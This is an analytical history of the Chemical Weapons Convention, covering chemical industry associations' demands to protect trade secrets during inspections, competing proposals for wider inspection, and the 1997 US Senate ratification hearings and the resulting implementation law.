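A penalty for stealing a secret does not compensate the company that lost it. American companies were generally willing to bear the ordinary expenses of an inspection, but some argued that they should be able to recover the value of a stolen secret. The industry asked for a simple administrative procedure to settle such claims without the expense of a lawsuit. A separate legal dispute concerned whether the US government would be liable at all.

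It was hard to decide how much a company should have to prove. A company that had to trace an exact path from an inspector to a competitor would probably never win, but if it had to prove very little, the government would end up insuring the industry against trade secret thefts that had nothing to do with the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested requiring a company to show that an inspection was more likely than not the cause, and perhaps also that it had made a serious effort to protect the secret. The office also considered an insurance fund paid for by the industry, but expected companies to refuse on the grounds that they should not have to pay for damage from inspections the treaty forced on them.

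Companies also worried about leaks from their own governments. American agencies generally protected confidential data well, but some information got out. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including foreign competitors, request government documents, so the industry wanted Congress to exempt everything that companies considered confidential.

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested a 1988 law on drug ingredients as a model for broader protection. That law requires chemical companies to report certain sales to the government, and requires the attorney general to prevent unauthorised disclosure of the reports. A company can sue someone who discloses its information illegally, but not the staff of the drug enforcement agency that receives the reports.

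### How much spying was there?

The best figures on industrial espionage came from a 1992 survey backed by the American Society for Industrial Security, a professional association. The survey went to 5,000 companies in many industries, and 246 replied anonymously. Eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied (73 per cent) reported attempts to steal their business information or technology, compared with 49 per cent of all the companies that replied.

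The eight companies reported 21 incidents but put a cost on only six, which came to $86.25 million. The thieves most often took customer lists, prices and information about manufacturing processes, which were among the things the associations wanted to keep from inspectors. Current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of the chemical incidents, and foreign companies or governments in 35 per cent. Across all industries, the survey recorded 280 per cent more incidents than a similar one in 1985, and foreign involvement had risen by 360 per cent.

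These numbers show that some chemical companies faced serious attempts at theft, but not how common the problem was. Only about 5 per cent of the companies replied, and those that had suffered a theft were probably more likely to reply. The 73 per cent figure is based on just 11 chemical companies, and would have fallen to 55 per cent if two of them had answered differently. The survey did not explain how companies had calculated their losses. The shares for employees and foreigners are also puzzling, because neither matches a whole number of incidents out of 21.

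The survey provides even less evidence about inspectors, since no chemical treaty inspections had taken place. At most, it supports the companies' claim that somebody would pay for the information an inspector might see. It also suggests that employees threatened chemical companies at least as much as foreign competitors and governments did.

### Why the associations came to favour wider inspections

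The rolling text concentrated routine inspections on a small fraction of the world's chemical plants. West Germany and Britain each proposed adding ad hoc inspections to reach more plants. Under both proposals, inspectors would look into chemicals on Schedules 1, 2 and 3.

In a paper on ad hoc inspections, CEFIC argued for a narrower approach, in which inspectors would check only that a plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals. One of its reasons was to prevent the loss of confidential information. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no commercial use, so in an ordinary plant an inspector can look for any trace of them and get close to a yes-or-no answer. Companies legally make and sell large amounts of the chemicals on the other schedules, so an inspector who finds one has to use the company's records to find out how much there is and where it goes. Most Western governments nevertheless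 thought that ad hoc inspections would be effective only if they covered Schedules 2 and 3.

On 24–27 June 1991 the major associations met the national delegations in Geneva and presented a joint paper. CMA and its foreign counterparts now proposed that every chemical plant in the world capable of making warfare agents or their precursors be subject to random inspection, whether or not it handled listed chemicals. In return, they wanted inspection procedures that would let companies protect their legitimate business interests. Negotiators adopted a less extensive version of the proposal.

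This reversed CMA's 1987 policy. It was less of a reversal for CEFIC, which had objected more to the questions inspectors would ask than to the number of plants they would visit. Greco, writing in November 1991, did not date CEFIC's paper, so it is unclear whether CEFIC gave up the narrower position or held both at once. The two positions are compatible in principle, since inspectors could visit many plants and look only for Schedule 1 chemicals at each.

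Wider inspections suited Western producers because most of the plants making dual-use chemicals were in Western countries. The existing plan, which was based on those chemicals, would send inspectors to Western companies and largely miss their competitors elsewhere. American companies did not want the treaty to make them less competitive, so they wanted the costs of inspections to fall fairly across all member states.

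A wider system would also make a visit to any one plant less likely, as long as the number of inspectors stayed about the same. If the OPCW could carry out 1,000 industrial inspections a year, it would visit each of 2,000 plants every two years on average, but each of 25,000 plants only about once every 25 years. Companies with listed chemicals would benefit greatly, while those without any would become subject to inspection for the first time but would rarely be visited.

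Random selection also had the advantage of not implying that anyone had done anything wrong. Greco thought the West German proposal for random selection would suit the industry better than the British quota proposal, because apolitical selection would encourage inspectors and companies to cooperate. The industry also hoped that more routine inspections would mean fewer challenge inspections, which would publicly suggest that a company had helped to violate the treaty.

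The associations also argued that a government could make weapons secretly by using an ordinary plant instead of one with listed chemicals, and that the possibility of a random visit might deter it. This is a good argument whatever the companies' motives were, but it doesn't explain why CMA changed its mind, because the same loophole existed in 1987. By 1991 several governments were proposing to inspect more plants, so CMA probably had the same reason to help write the rules as it had after the Soviet reversal in 1987.

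The table lists the protections the associations and their members wanted in return. The dates show when the industry's position was on record, which may be later than when it first raised the issue.

| No. | Demand | Main reasons | Who wanted it, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report only what verification needs, in broad ranges where possible | Competitors could combine the figures and reconstruct a process | CMA, 1993 | Office of Technology Assessment |
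| 2 | Agree each plant's inspection terms in advance | Each plant has different secrets to protect | The chemical industry generally, by 1991 | Greco |
| 3 | Give notice of routine visits and limit their length and frequency | Staff need time to cover sensitive equipment, and long or frequent visits reveal more and disrupt production | American industry, which sought limits on intrusiveness during the negotiations | Burck and Snyder |
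| 4 | Keep sensitive records and samples on site | Records and full chemical analyses can reveal far more than a treaty violation | The industry during the negotiations (samples); CMA, 1993 (limits on records) | Office of Technology Assessment |
| 5 | Vet inspectors and bind them to secrecy | Inspectors may have links to competitors | The world chemical industry during the negotiations (secrecy); no particular association named (vetting) | Office of Technology Assessment |
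| 6 | Punish leaks and compensate losses | Theft is hard to prove, and a stolen secret loses its value | The world chemical industry during the negotiations (penalties); American industry, 1993 (compensation) | Office of Technology Assessment |
| 7 | Shield data given to governments | Competitors already obtain companies' reports to regulators | CMA and American industry, 1992–93 | Office of Technology Assessment |

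## The case for wider inspection and less secrecy

The associations wanted inspectors to learn only what they needed to know, but some governments and analysts feared that a treaty too protective of secrets might let a state cheat unnoticed. They wanted inspectors to have access to more places, and Greco warned against making the treaty organisation too secretive about what it found.

### The American draft of 1984

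When George Bush, then the US vice president, presented the American draft treaty in Geneva on 18 April 1984, he argued that "no sensible Government" signs a treaty unless it can check "that it is getting what it contracted for" (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting*, 1984). For chemical weapons, that meant knowing that every other member had declared all its stocks and plants, and that it had destroyed its stocks and its declared weapons plants.

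Inspectors posted at known sites could confirm the destruction, but they couldn't confirm that a declaration was complete, because any undeclared stocks or plants would be elsewhere. Bush therefore proposed an "open invitation", under which members would open all their military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities to inspectors at short notice. He acknowledged that all governments have secrets and that such openness "would come at a price", but said the United States was willing to accept that.

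Western governments also argued that inspections were fairer than the alternatives. Only the two superpowers had spy satellites and other intelligence good enough to be much use in monitoring a treaty, and they might not share what they knew for fear of exposing their sources. International inspectors would give every member the same evidence. Bernauer reports that the non-aligned states agreed.

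The draft was narrower than Bush's argument, because host countries could still refuse inspections of purely private premises. Even at a government site, only a special panel could start an inspection. The panel would have two Western members, two socialist members and one non-aligned member, and the United States and the Soviet Union would both have seats.

Tass, the Soviet news agency, objected that the U.S. draft treaty would open all Soviet chemical works to inspection, because they belonged to the state, but would exempt most American ones, because they were private, according to the New Zealand Press' *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (1984). The chief Soviet negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, later called the draft a setback, "especially on verification", as NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* reported. Tass had found a real weakness, although Moscow was not asking for wider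 inspections at the time and still opposed challenge inspections that a host could not refuse. A government that needs to know there are no hidden weapons plants needs to know this about private plants too. By 1989 the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover all private plants, including those that American companies owned abroad.

CMA answered in its 1987 policy that no routine inspection system could be foolproof. It was right, and negotiators could not agree on how much checking would be enough. One principle was that inspectors should be able to detect any violation large enough to matter militarily, but Bernauer pointed out that how large that is depends on a country's location, its enemies and how useful it thinks chemical weapons are.

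But Bush's case did not depend on perfect inspections. In the same speech, he described the essence of verification as deterring violations "through the risk of detection". A moderate chance of being caught may deter a government, but not if it can use a plant that inspectors will never visit. The number of plants open to inspection is therefore very important.

### Close checks at a few plants

The rolling text did badly by that standard. At the end of 1989, it provided for declarations and inspections at plants handling the main group of Schedule 2 chemicals. Companies with Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, would have to declare them, but negotiators had not agreed to inspections. Plants without listed chemicals would face no routine checks, even if they could switch quickly to making weapons. Two years later, Greco found that negotiators had worked out costly and highly intrusive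 checks for a few plants, but that coverage was still "far from being satisfactory".

Inspections could also miss parts of the sites they covered. A company might have to declare only one production line at a large site, although other lines could also make chemical agents. Challenge inspections were supposed to deal with such cases, but another state first had to become suspicious, and Bernauer noted that a violation might not arouse suspicion.

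West Germany argued for ad hoc inspections in January 1988, in *Verification of non-production* (1988). It wanted to select the plants at random, while Britain proposed a quota system in 1989. By August 1989 West Germany had also tried its proposed procedure at a real site, as the title of its *Report on a trial inspection* (1989) indicates.

Random selection helps protect companies' secrets, because no government can steer inspectors towards a plant whose technology interests its own industry. But it doesn't limit what inspectors ask once they arrive. CEFIC wanted inspectors on these visits to look only for Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to protect confidential information.

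### The Swedish alternative

On 4 February 1991, Sweden proposed a more radical change, which would replace the separate rules for different kinds of industrial plant with a single system. Companies would declare any site that produced more than a certain quantity of Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals. They would also declare any site that used one of nine production processes suitable for making listed chemicals, even if the site was making something else. Inspectors could arrive at short notice and enter any production plant on a declared site.

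There would be no facility agreements. Sweden estimated that each one would take 50 to 100 days of work to negotiate. With about 1,000 plants worldwide needing one, the negotiations would take 50,000 to 100,000 days of work before inspections could begin, or roughly 230 to 450 years for one person. Some agreements would also need renegotiating whenever a plant changed its process.

Each member state would propose one to ten inspections a year, and the treaty organisation would draw the sites at random from the combined list. This would give governments some influence over the choice of sites without letting any of them send inspectors to a particular plant. Every producer of Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals would also receive an initial visit.

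*Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991), a consultants' report for the US arms control agency, found that the Swedish system would allow twice as many industrial inspections as the rolling text, with about the same number of inspectors.

| | Rolling text | Swedish proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area open to routine inspection | The declared part of a site | The whole site |
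| Terms of the visit | A separate agreement for many plants | General rules for all plants |
| Main method | Checking quantities against records | Looking around and taking samples |
| Industrial inspections per year | About 700 | About 1,400 |
| Inspectors needed | About 250 | About 250 |

The saving came from making each visit shorter. In the trial inspections that governments had run, checking records and adding up quantities took the most time, and Swedish-style inspectors would do little of either. Ross and colleagues assumed that six inspectors could finish in two days, which is 12 days of inspectors' work. Each inspector would spend 80 days a year on inspections, so even 1,600 visits would require only 240 inspectors:

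1,600 × 12 ÷ 80 = 240

If each visit took 48 days of inspectors' work instead, the organisation would need 960 inspectors. The claim that wider coverage would cost no more therefore depends heavily on visits being short. The figure of 700 inspections under the rolling text is also uncertain, because about 500 of them are visits to Schedule 3 plants or under an ad hoc scheme, and negotiators had not settled either.

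The wider coverage would still have been substantial. Ross and colleagues expected the random draw to include about 5,000 sites. If 120 member states each requested ten inspections, inspectors would make at most 1,200 visits a year, so a typical site would have at most about a one in four chance of being chosen each year. A government planning to make weapons over several years would face a serious risk of inspection.

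The proposal would have mixed effects on companies' secrecy. Inspectors would spend less time on production records, and confidential business information would stay on site. Ross and colleagues also wanted the inspectors' instruments set to detect only listed chemicals, because they thought identifying unknown ones would be needlessly intrusive. But inspectors could enter production buildings unrelated to the declared chemicals, and no agreement with the company would fix in advance what they could see. Greco thought opening whole sites could make inspections more effective but would probably make secrets harder to protect.

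The associations wanted to keep facility agreements, but they disagreed with Sweden much less about the number of plants to be inspected. Their proposal for random inspections came only four months after the Swedish paper. The main dispute was now over what inspectors could do inside a plant, and the Swedish system shows that they can inspect more plants without examining each one more closely.

### A warning from nuclear inspections

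The International Atomic Energy Agency's record of keeping secrets reassured CMA, but Greco saw a drawback in it. Under its model agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, the agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person. The agency treated its inspection results as confidential, and only its director general could authorise the release of information.

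By 1991 few people were complaining about leaks. The main concern was whether the agency could warn governments about the spread of nuclear weapons early enough for them to respond, and calls were growing for it to tell the public more. Greco concluded that very strict confidentiality could obstruct the openness that gives countries confidence in an arms control treaty.

Suppose inspectors visit a chemical plant and find nothing conclusive, but still have doubts. If the treaty organisation tells other members only that the visit took place, those members cannot judge whether the doubts are serious or compare them with what they know from other sources. Even a clean result may not reassure a suspicious neighbouring country that has to take the organisation's word for it.

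A confidential report limits what everyone else learns from inspectors, which is a different problem from a company covering a gauge to limit what the inspectors themselves learn. The associations wanted both kinds of protection, but Greco's warning is mainly about reports, so it is compatible with letting companies shield their equipment, as long as inspectors can still reach a conclusion and explain it to the member states.

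Negotiators were already working on the problem. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) lists a classification system for confidential information among its working papers. Its four levels ranged from information anyone could see to information that could not leave the plant. Under the draft Confidentiality Annex, a state could make information about itself confidential by designating it so, which might let a government hide something embarrassing.

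But the draft annex also required the organisation to routinely give members the data they needed to be assured of each other's compliance. That would address much of Greco's concern about governments, but less of the concern about the public, which would be told about the treaty's operation only in general terms unless a state agreed to release more. Much would also depend on who decided which data members needed.

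Greco's evidence was limited, as he named no country that had used the nuclear agency's confidentiality rules to hide cheating. Nuclear inspectors also had an easier job than chemical inspectors, because they tracked only plutonium, uranium and thorium, whose radioactivity makes them easier to detect. Chemical inspectors might learn more secrets, which supports the companies' case for confidentiality, but their findings would also be harder for other states to check.

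Some delegations in Geneva thought the confidentiality problem had been exaggerated. According to Bernauer, they believed the treaty could be limited to requiring information that inspectors needed, and that staff rules and the format of inspections could address any remaining concerns. This is close to what CMA wanted, so the two sides disagreed less about the principle than about how much information was necessary.

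A West German trial gave some support to the delegations' view. In August 1989 inspectors visited an air force ammunition depot and combined random checks with an expert assessment of indirect signs. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) concluded that inspectors could dispel a suspicion of chemical weapons with fairly high certainty and without learning sensitive information. But a depot, where inspectors want to know whether any munitions contain chemical agents, is a more favourable test than a factory, where they may have to understand a process that the company wants to keep secret.

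### Why some non-aligned states resisted

Some of the governments most worried about intrusive inspections had little to do with the Western chemical industry. Argentina, Brazil, China, India and Yugoslavia feared that another state would demand a challenge inspection to embarrass them or gather intelligence. They could still prefer international inspectors to superpower satellites, because they objected to a rival being able to send the inspectors.

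Their objections to observers fit this explanation. The rolling text allowed the state that requested a challenge inspection to send an observer with the team, and some non-aligned countries opposed this. An observer would work for the accusing government, unlike the inspectors, who would work for the treaty organisation. Greco thought observers were necessary, partly because a state that had sent one would find it harder to dispute the result. He wanted the treaty to specify which parts of the inspection observers could attend, where they could go and who they could talk to.

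Non-aligned states also cared about confidential information. Greco considered the risk of losing it one of the main reasons they were reluctant to accept mandatory challenge inspections. Argentina, Brazil and India were developing chemical industries, but Bernauer notes that they were also developing nuclear reprocessing plants, and some developing countries cited national security in resisting intrusive checks. Negotiators recognised that the same treaty language could protect commercial and state secrets. A rule that companies wanted for their recipes could also help a government keep inspectors away from a military site.

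The remedies for trade secrets would not have removed the political objection. Keeping production records in a locked cabinet does not help a government that has been publicly accused of making nerve gas. Random selection would prevent a rival from choosing the target of a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection has to begin with an accusation.

In 1989 the chairman of the Geneva talks held consultations on challenge inspections, and the resulting paper supported inspections "anywhere, at any time and without delay", with no right of refusal. The host could suggest ways to protect sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty, or offer an alternative to full access, but it would have to make every effort to agree with the other side on how to establish the facts. The paper did not settle whether the host would negotiate with the inspectors or with its accuser, or who would decide if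 they could not agree.

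## The case that trade secrets were still not safe enough

American opponents of the treaty made the opposite criticism, that inspections would expose companies' secrets despite all the protections. They pressed it hardest during the ratification fight. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (September 1996) recommended that the Senate approve the treaty, with seven conditions and 11 declarations. But the Senate did not vote until April 1997, days before the treaty was due to take effect with or without the United States.

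On 15 April 1997 the committee heard from business witnesses. Its chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed the treaty, and its senior Democrat, Joseph Biden, supported it. The witness who best explained the danger to small companies had not taken a side, though most of the others had.

### What a small company had to lose

Ralph Johnson was a vice president of Dixie Chemical, a Houston company with about 200 employees that made speciality organic chemicals. According to the hearing record, he supported the aim of the ban, left the senators to judge whether the treaty would work, and did not expect the paperwork to be unduly burdensome. Dixie made none of the chemicals on the treaty's three schedules, but it would have to declare its unlisted organic chemicals, and the declaration would open its plant to routine inspections.

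Johnson worried that an inspector who watched a reactor could learn everything that made Dixie's method valuable. He said a maker of ethylene or another bulk chemical would probably lose little this way, because competitors could already license the technology from engineering firms. Bulk producers compete on plant size, location and utilization, and on what they pay for raw materials.

Speciality producers compete on know-how. They make a few thousand to a few million pounds of a chemical a year, in batches, and often use the same equipment for several products in turn. Each company develops its own methods and does not license them unless it plans to stop making the product. Johnson said the secret would be "gone forever" if an inspector learned Dixie's method.

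A company that depends on one process could lose its whole business if its trade secrets leaked, whereas a large company could survive on its other products. A small company would also have fewer people to prepare its plant for an inspection and less money to sue over a leak. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the threat was probably greatest for American companies, because they led the world in many new processes while many foreign producers used older ones that were already widely known.

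Biden replied that Dixie was very unlikely to receive an inspection. The treaty allowed at most 20 routine inspections a year in any one country for Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals combined. Biden put the number of American sites in those groups at about 1,900. If inspectors used the whole quota and chose sites at random, each site could expect a visit about once in 95 years:

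1,900 ÷ 20 = 95

Even if companies lost a vital secret in one visit out of ten, each site's risk of losing one would be only about 1 in 950 a year. Plants like Dixie's would also have no routine inspections for the first three years.

Johnson asked whether the limit could rise. Biden first said any increase would need the Senate's approval, then conceded that it might not, because the limit was in an annex. In a letter to Johnson that May, he said member states could in theory raise it, but that this was highly unlikely and the United States would strongly oppose it. The low odds of inspection are a good answer to the claim that inspections would damage the industry as a whole. They are less comforting to the owner of a plant that was inspected and lost trade secrets, who would bear the entire loss unless someone paid compensation.

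### Who spoke for small companies?

Helms pointed out that CMA represented only 191 companies. He said the government's most conservative estimate was that the treaty would affect 3,000. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had also run a large pharmaceutical company, had told the committee a week earlier that big companies would cope with the rules "a whale of a lot better" than small ones, and that this could help keep smaller competitors out. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher, repeated the argument at the hearing. If they were right, CMA's support showed mainly that its members could afford to comply with the treaty.

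The criticism had some basis. CMA's claim to speak for the industry rested on its members' share of production capacity, and a few large companies can account for most of that capacity. Many small companies knew nothing about the treaty. In early 1993 the US arms control agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars in five cities, and only 110 took part, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

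But CMA also represented smaller companies. Its president, Fred Webber, said that a third of its members had annual sales below $100 million and that one member with concerns was sitting at the witness table. He evidently meant Dixie.

Another member, Sterling Chemicals, sent a letter objecting to foreign inspectors having "almost unlimited access to process knowledge and data". The company expected to spend at least $200,000 to $300,000 preparing for and managing one inspection. Webber was surprised, because a senior Sterling executive had just signed a letter from CMA's board endorsing the treaty. In its own letter, Sterling supported a worldwide ban and did not ask the Senate to reject the treaty, so both letters could be sincere.

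Kevin Kearns, president of the United States Business and Industrial Council, did call for the convention to be rejected. His group had about 1,000 member companies, mostly family-owned or closely held. He accepted that a company might fill in a declaration in two and a half hours, but said it might first need hundreds of hours to find out whether it used a relevant chemical. Fines of up to $50,000 for mistakes made guessing too risky. This was a fair worry for companies that used Schedule 2 chemicals, but Kearns also mentioned brewers and food processors, most of which did not have to file declarations.

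The best evidence that small speciality companies could accept the treaty came from their own trade association, the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA), which had about 260 members, typically small businesses. One of its managers had reviewed the Office of Technology Assessment's study in 1993, and its president, Graydon Powers, later wrote to the Senate in support of ratification. His letter appears in *Business backs the CWC*, a campaign fact sheet from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

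When the government proposed regulations in 1999, SOCMA submitted 12 pages of comments on the rules and four on the forms, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, an index of the responses. SOCMA's endorsement does not prove that every member agreed, but it weakens the claim that only large companies wanted the treaty.

Both sides also tried to enlist the National Federation of Independent Business. After someone said in a Senate debate that the federation opposed the treaty, its vice president, Dan Danner, told the Wall Street Journal that this was "100% incorrect" and that its members were not going to be affected. The White House Working Group listed his statement as business support, although he had only denied that the federation opposed the treaty. Kearns thought the statement irrelevant because most of the federation's members ran businesses such as luncheonettes and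 insurance agencies, and he was right that it offered little evidence about small manufacturers.

### How many companies would the treaty affect?

The official estimate of the number of American sites with duties under the treaty fell by more than 80 per cent in four years. Opponents kept using higher figures, including one from the Heritage Foundation in September 1996.

| Date | Estimate | Who gave it |
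|---|---|---|
| 1993 | At least 11,200 plants | Office of Technology Assessment, from early government estimates |
| October 1994 | 6,300 | The administration, according to Helms |
| May 1996 | 3,000 | The administration, according to Helms |
| September 1996 | More than 7,700 production facilities | Heritage Foundation |
| April 1997 | Up to 8,000 companies | Forbes |
| April 1997 | About 2,000 plant sites | Department of Commerce |

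Helms said the number had gone down "like the Titanic" and accused the administration of lowering it to reassure the Senate. He read the government's database as showing that officials had no new information about 5,583 of the facilities and that only 668 had acknowledged that the treaty would give them new duties.

Biden's explanation for the lower estimate came from the Commerce Department and the Small Business Administration. Closer analysis had shown that many plants fell below the thresholds, and member states planned to exempt whole industries, including makers of plastics and beer. These were good reasons for a lower estimate, but Helms was right that it was uncertain, because member states were not due to approve some of the exemptions until 6 May, after the Senate's vote. The two sides also switched between counting companies and counting plant sites, although one company may own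 many sites.

The number of companies covered was a better measure of the paperwork than of the risk to trade secrets. About 1,800 of the 2,000 companies would only have to report the range in which their production fell, without naming a chemical, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, another White House fact sheet. About 140 would have to give more detail. William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, expected inspectors to make routine visits to about 40 commercial sites a year.

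Some companies that complained had misunderstood the rules. The oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock thought it might have to spend $500,000 a year reporting chemicals such as chlorine, sulphur and ammonia. None of the chemicals it named was an organic compound or on the treaty's schedules.

Wayne Spears had a similar problem. He owned a California company with 1,100 employees that made plastic pipe fittings. To protect his methods, he kept even his equipment suppliers out of the plants. He said he would not go ahead with another half a million square feet of factory space while the treaty's effects were uncertain. Biden said that Spears would face no inspections at all. That was reasonable for routine inspections, since the company made fittings rather than chemicals, but it was too strong as a general promise, because a challenge inspection could go anywhere.

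CMA also had to correct its $600 million estimate of the trade at risk. It had presented the figure as lost exports, but Webber now said that it included imports. *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a paper from the Senate Republican Policy Committee, cited a later CMA estimate of at most $227 million in exports, or about 0.38 per cent of American chemical exports.

### Spying under cover of an inspection

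The most detailed warning about espionage came from Kathleen Bailey, a former assistant director of the US arms control agency who by then worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. She told the committee that using inspections to spy was "easy, effective, and all but impossible to detect".

Her evidence came from mock inspections by the US government. In one, scientists collected soil and water a few feet to a few metres from buildings producing rocket propellant. Even without samples from inside, they could usually tell whether the propellant was for strategic or tactical missiles, and they identified some of the secret ingredients. But they could not reproduce the exact formulas, and they had to combine several methods, many of which would not be appropriate in a treaty inspection.

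The results from two ordinary chemical plants were more relevant, because the scientists did not need such a range of methods. At one plant they could still detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production ended. At the other, they tested soil and water from outside the buildings with a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, the standard instrument for treaty inspections. They identified the product and some details of the process, including intermediate chemicals and reducing agents.

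Reinsch replied that government escorts had procedures to ensure that inspectors got only appropriate information from the instruments. In a challenge inspection, officials would also consult the company and use managed access to keep inspectors away from its secrets. Bailey answered that shielding the inside of a building would not help if the evidence was in the soil outside. An inspector could also wipe a surface with a handkerchief or draw air into a sampling device disguised as a pen. Instruments would retain some residue even after thorough cleaning, and a company that wanted to keep the contaminated parts would have to pay about $15,000 per inspection.

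Bailey showed that a few samples could reveal valuable information about a process, but not that a competitor could copy the process from them. A competitor also might not need an inspector, since an employee or contractor could take the same soil more easily. The 1992 espionage survey had found that insiders were responsible for many thefts.

Bruce Merrifield, a chemist and former assistant secretary of commerce, put American losses from industrial espionage at $25 billion to $100 billion a year and said the treaty would "open the floodgates". He was right that process technology was important to American competitiveness, but he did not explain how much a few dozen inspections a year would add to those losses.

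Biden thought a challenge inspection would be a clumsy way to steal secrets. The accusing country could not put its own inspector on the team, so it would need an accomplice from another country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council could also stop an abusive request, but only with a three-quarters majority (31 votes) within 12 hours. Bailey added that the accusing country did not have to name the exact site until 12 hours before the inspectors reached the country, which left the council little time to judge the request.

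Helms went further and wrongly said that the accuser did not have to give any reason. The Office of Technology Assessment had explained that the request had to include the general nature of the suspected violation.

Webber said that CMA had shared many of these worries at first, so it had helped write the inspection procedures. He pointed to facility agreements and to penalties for inspectors who disclosed secrets. Bailey replied that he was mainly describing routine inspections, while she was worried about challenge inspections. Even for routine inspections, facility agreements were optional for plants like Dixie's. Reinsch promised that his department would help Dixie negotiate one that kept inspectors out of sensitive areas, but the company would be relying on officials to keep that promise.

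Helms also quoted Will Carpenter, who had led CMA's work on the treaty, as saying in 1989 that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber answered that the statement was eight years old, and that Carpenter now thought the finished treaty gave companies the protection they needed. The protections had improved since 1989, but they could not remove all risk from an inspection. CMA argued that the treaty's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, which is easier to accept for a company that could withstand losing a secret.

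### Warrants and the question of who pays

Forbes and Kearns argued that the treaty would let foreign inspectors search American factories without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and normally requires officials to get a warrant from a judge, who must find "probable cause", meaning a fair probability that the search will uncover evidence of a crime.

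Most companies would probably consent to routine inspections, but a few might refuse, and the inspectors would have no grounds for suspicion to show a judge when they asked for a warrant. The Supreme Court had allowed some searches without warrants in closely regulated industries. In 1981 it upheld unannounced safety inspections of mines, partly because the law required them at regular intervals. Treaty inspections would be far less regular, and it was unclear whether chemical plants counted as closely regulated. In a 1986 case about aerial photographs of a Dow plant, the court sided with the government but found that chemical companies still had some right to privacy.

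An administrative warrant offered a simpler solution. In 1978, the court had required one for workplace safety inspections when the owner refused entry. To get one, officials only have to show that they chose the site under a neutral general plan. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that some lawyers doubted that treaty inspections would qualify, because the choice of plants would depend partly on how easily they could make weapons. Others thought courts would be less strict with an international treaty than with a domestic regulation.

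Challenge inspections were harder to fit into American law. They start from suspicion of a violation, so the government would need a criminal warrant if the owner refused entry. The accusing country might not want to reveal the intelligence that would establish probable cause. The treaty let a host take its constitutional obligations into account when deciding how much access to give, so if a judge denied the warrant, the United States could keep the inspectors out without violating the treaty.

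At the hearing, Biden offered to add a condition requiring criminal warrants for challenge inspections. Bailey then asked why the United States should sign a treaty that it might not fully apply to itself, and suggested that Iran could adopt similar protections to avoid inspections. Biden complained that when supporters fixed one weakness, opponents said the fix made another worse. "They're both true", Bailey replied. The conflict she identified was real, but it would affect any treaty that sent inspectors to private property in the United States, so it was a reason to reject all such treaties rather than to improve this one.

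A separate problem was who would compensate a company for a stolen secret. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case Monsanto had brought, that trade secrets can count as property. But an inspector would work for the OPCW, which had immunity from lawsuits. Even if the OPCW lifted an inspector's immunity, the company would have to prove the theft, and the inspector might not have enough money to pay.

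That left the US government as a possible source of compensation. Some lawyers argued that it was not responsible for a thief who acted outside the treaty's rules. Others replied that it had deliberately exposed companies to the risk and could force them to admit inspectors. Even if a court accepted the second argument, the government could use its general immunity from lawsuits to avoid paying damages. Companies would have a dependable remedy only if Congress waived that immunity.

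### What American law added

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998. The conditions and the act met several of the critics' demands and some that the industry had made since the negotiations.

The rules on warrants addressed the constitutional objection. If an owner refuses entry, the government must seek an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. Opponents had demanded this protection more loudly than any other, but it was a small concession because Biden had already offered it for challenge inspections, and Reinsch had testified that the government would always obtain a warrant if a company refused.

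Congress gave American companies much of what they had asked for on compensation in 1993. The act lets a company sue the US government if an OPCW inspector takes its property, including confidential business information. The company must first present enough evidence to support its claim, and then the government has to disprove it. The court considers, among other things, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This standard is easier for companies to meet than the more-likely-than-not test that the Office of Technology Assessment had suggested.

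But the industry had wanted a simple administrative procedure, and companies have to sue instead. A company must also give the government a year's notice before suing for the loss of its property. A small company that had just lost its main product might struggle to wait that long.

Two less prominent provisions concern American officials. The act exempts confidential business information from release under the Freedom of Information Act, as the industry had asked. It also bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors. Sterling had worried that these agencies would use treaty inspections to look for violations of their own rules.

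Both the Senate's conditions and the act prohibit sending samples from American inspections to laboratories abroad. The ban only partly met the industry's demand for analysis at the plant, since samples can still leave the plant. It also responded to fears like Bailey's about what a foreign laboratory could learn, though it would not stop an inspector who took a sample secretly.

The act also lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that may threaten national security. This met a demand from the treaty's opponents more than from the chemical industry. RPC had reported critics' complaint that the United States could not halt a challenge inspection on its own, and Bailey had warned that laboratories like hers would have to admit foreign inspectors. CMA had asked for limits on what inspectors could see, not a presidential veto. The treaty gives no member such a veto, and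 the United States had spent much of the 1980s trying to persuade the Soviet Union to give up the right to refuse inspections.

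## How much of the final text was the industry's doing

The convention that states signed in January 1993 met most of the associations' demands at least in part, though it provided no compensation for stolen secrets. The associations' lobbying was not necessarily the reason for every rule they had asked for, because defence ministries and developing countries wanted many of the same limits on inspectors.

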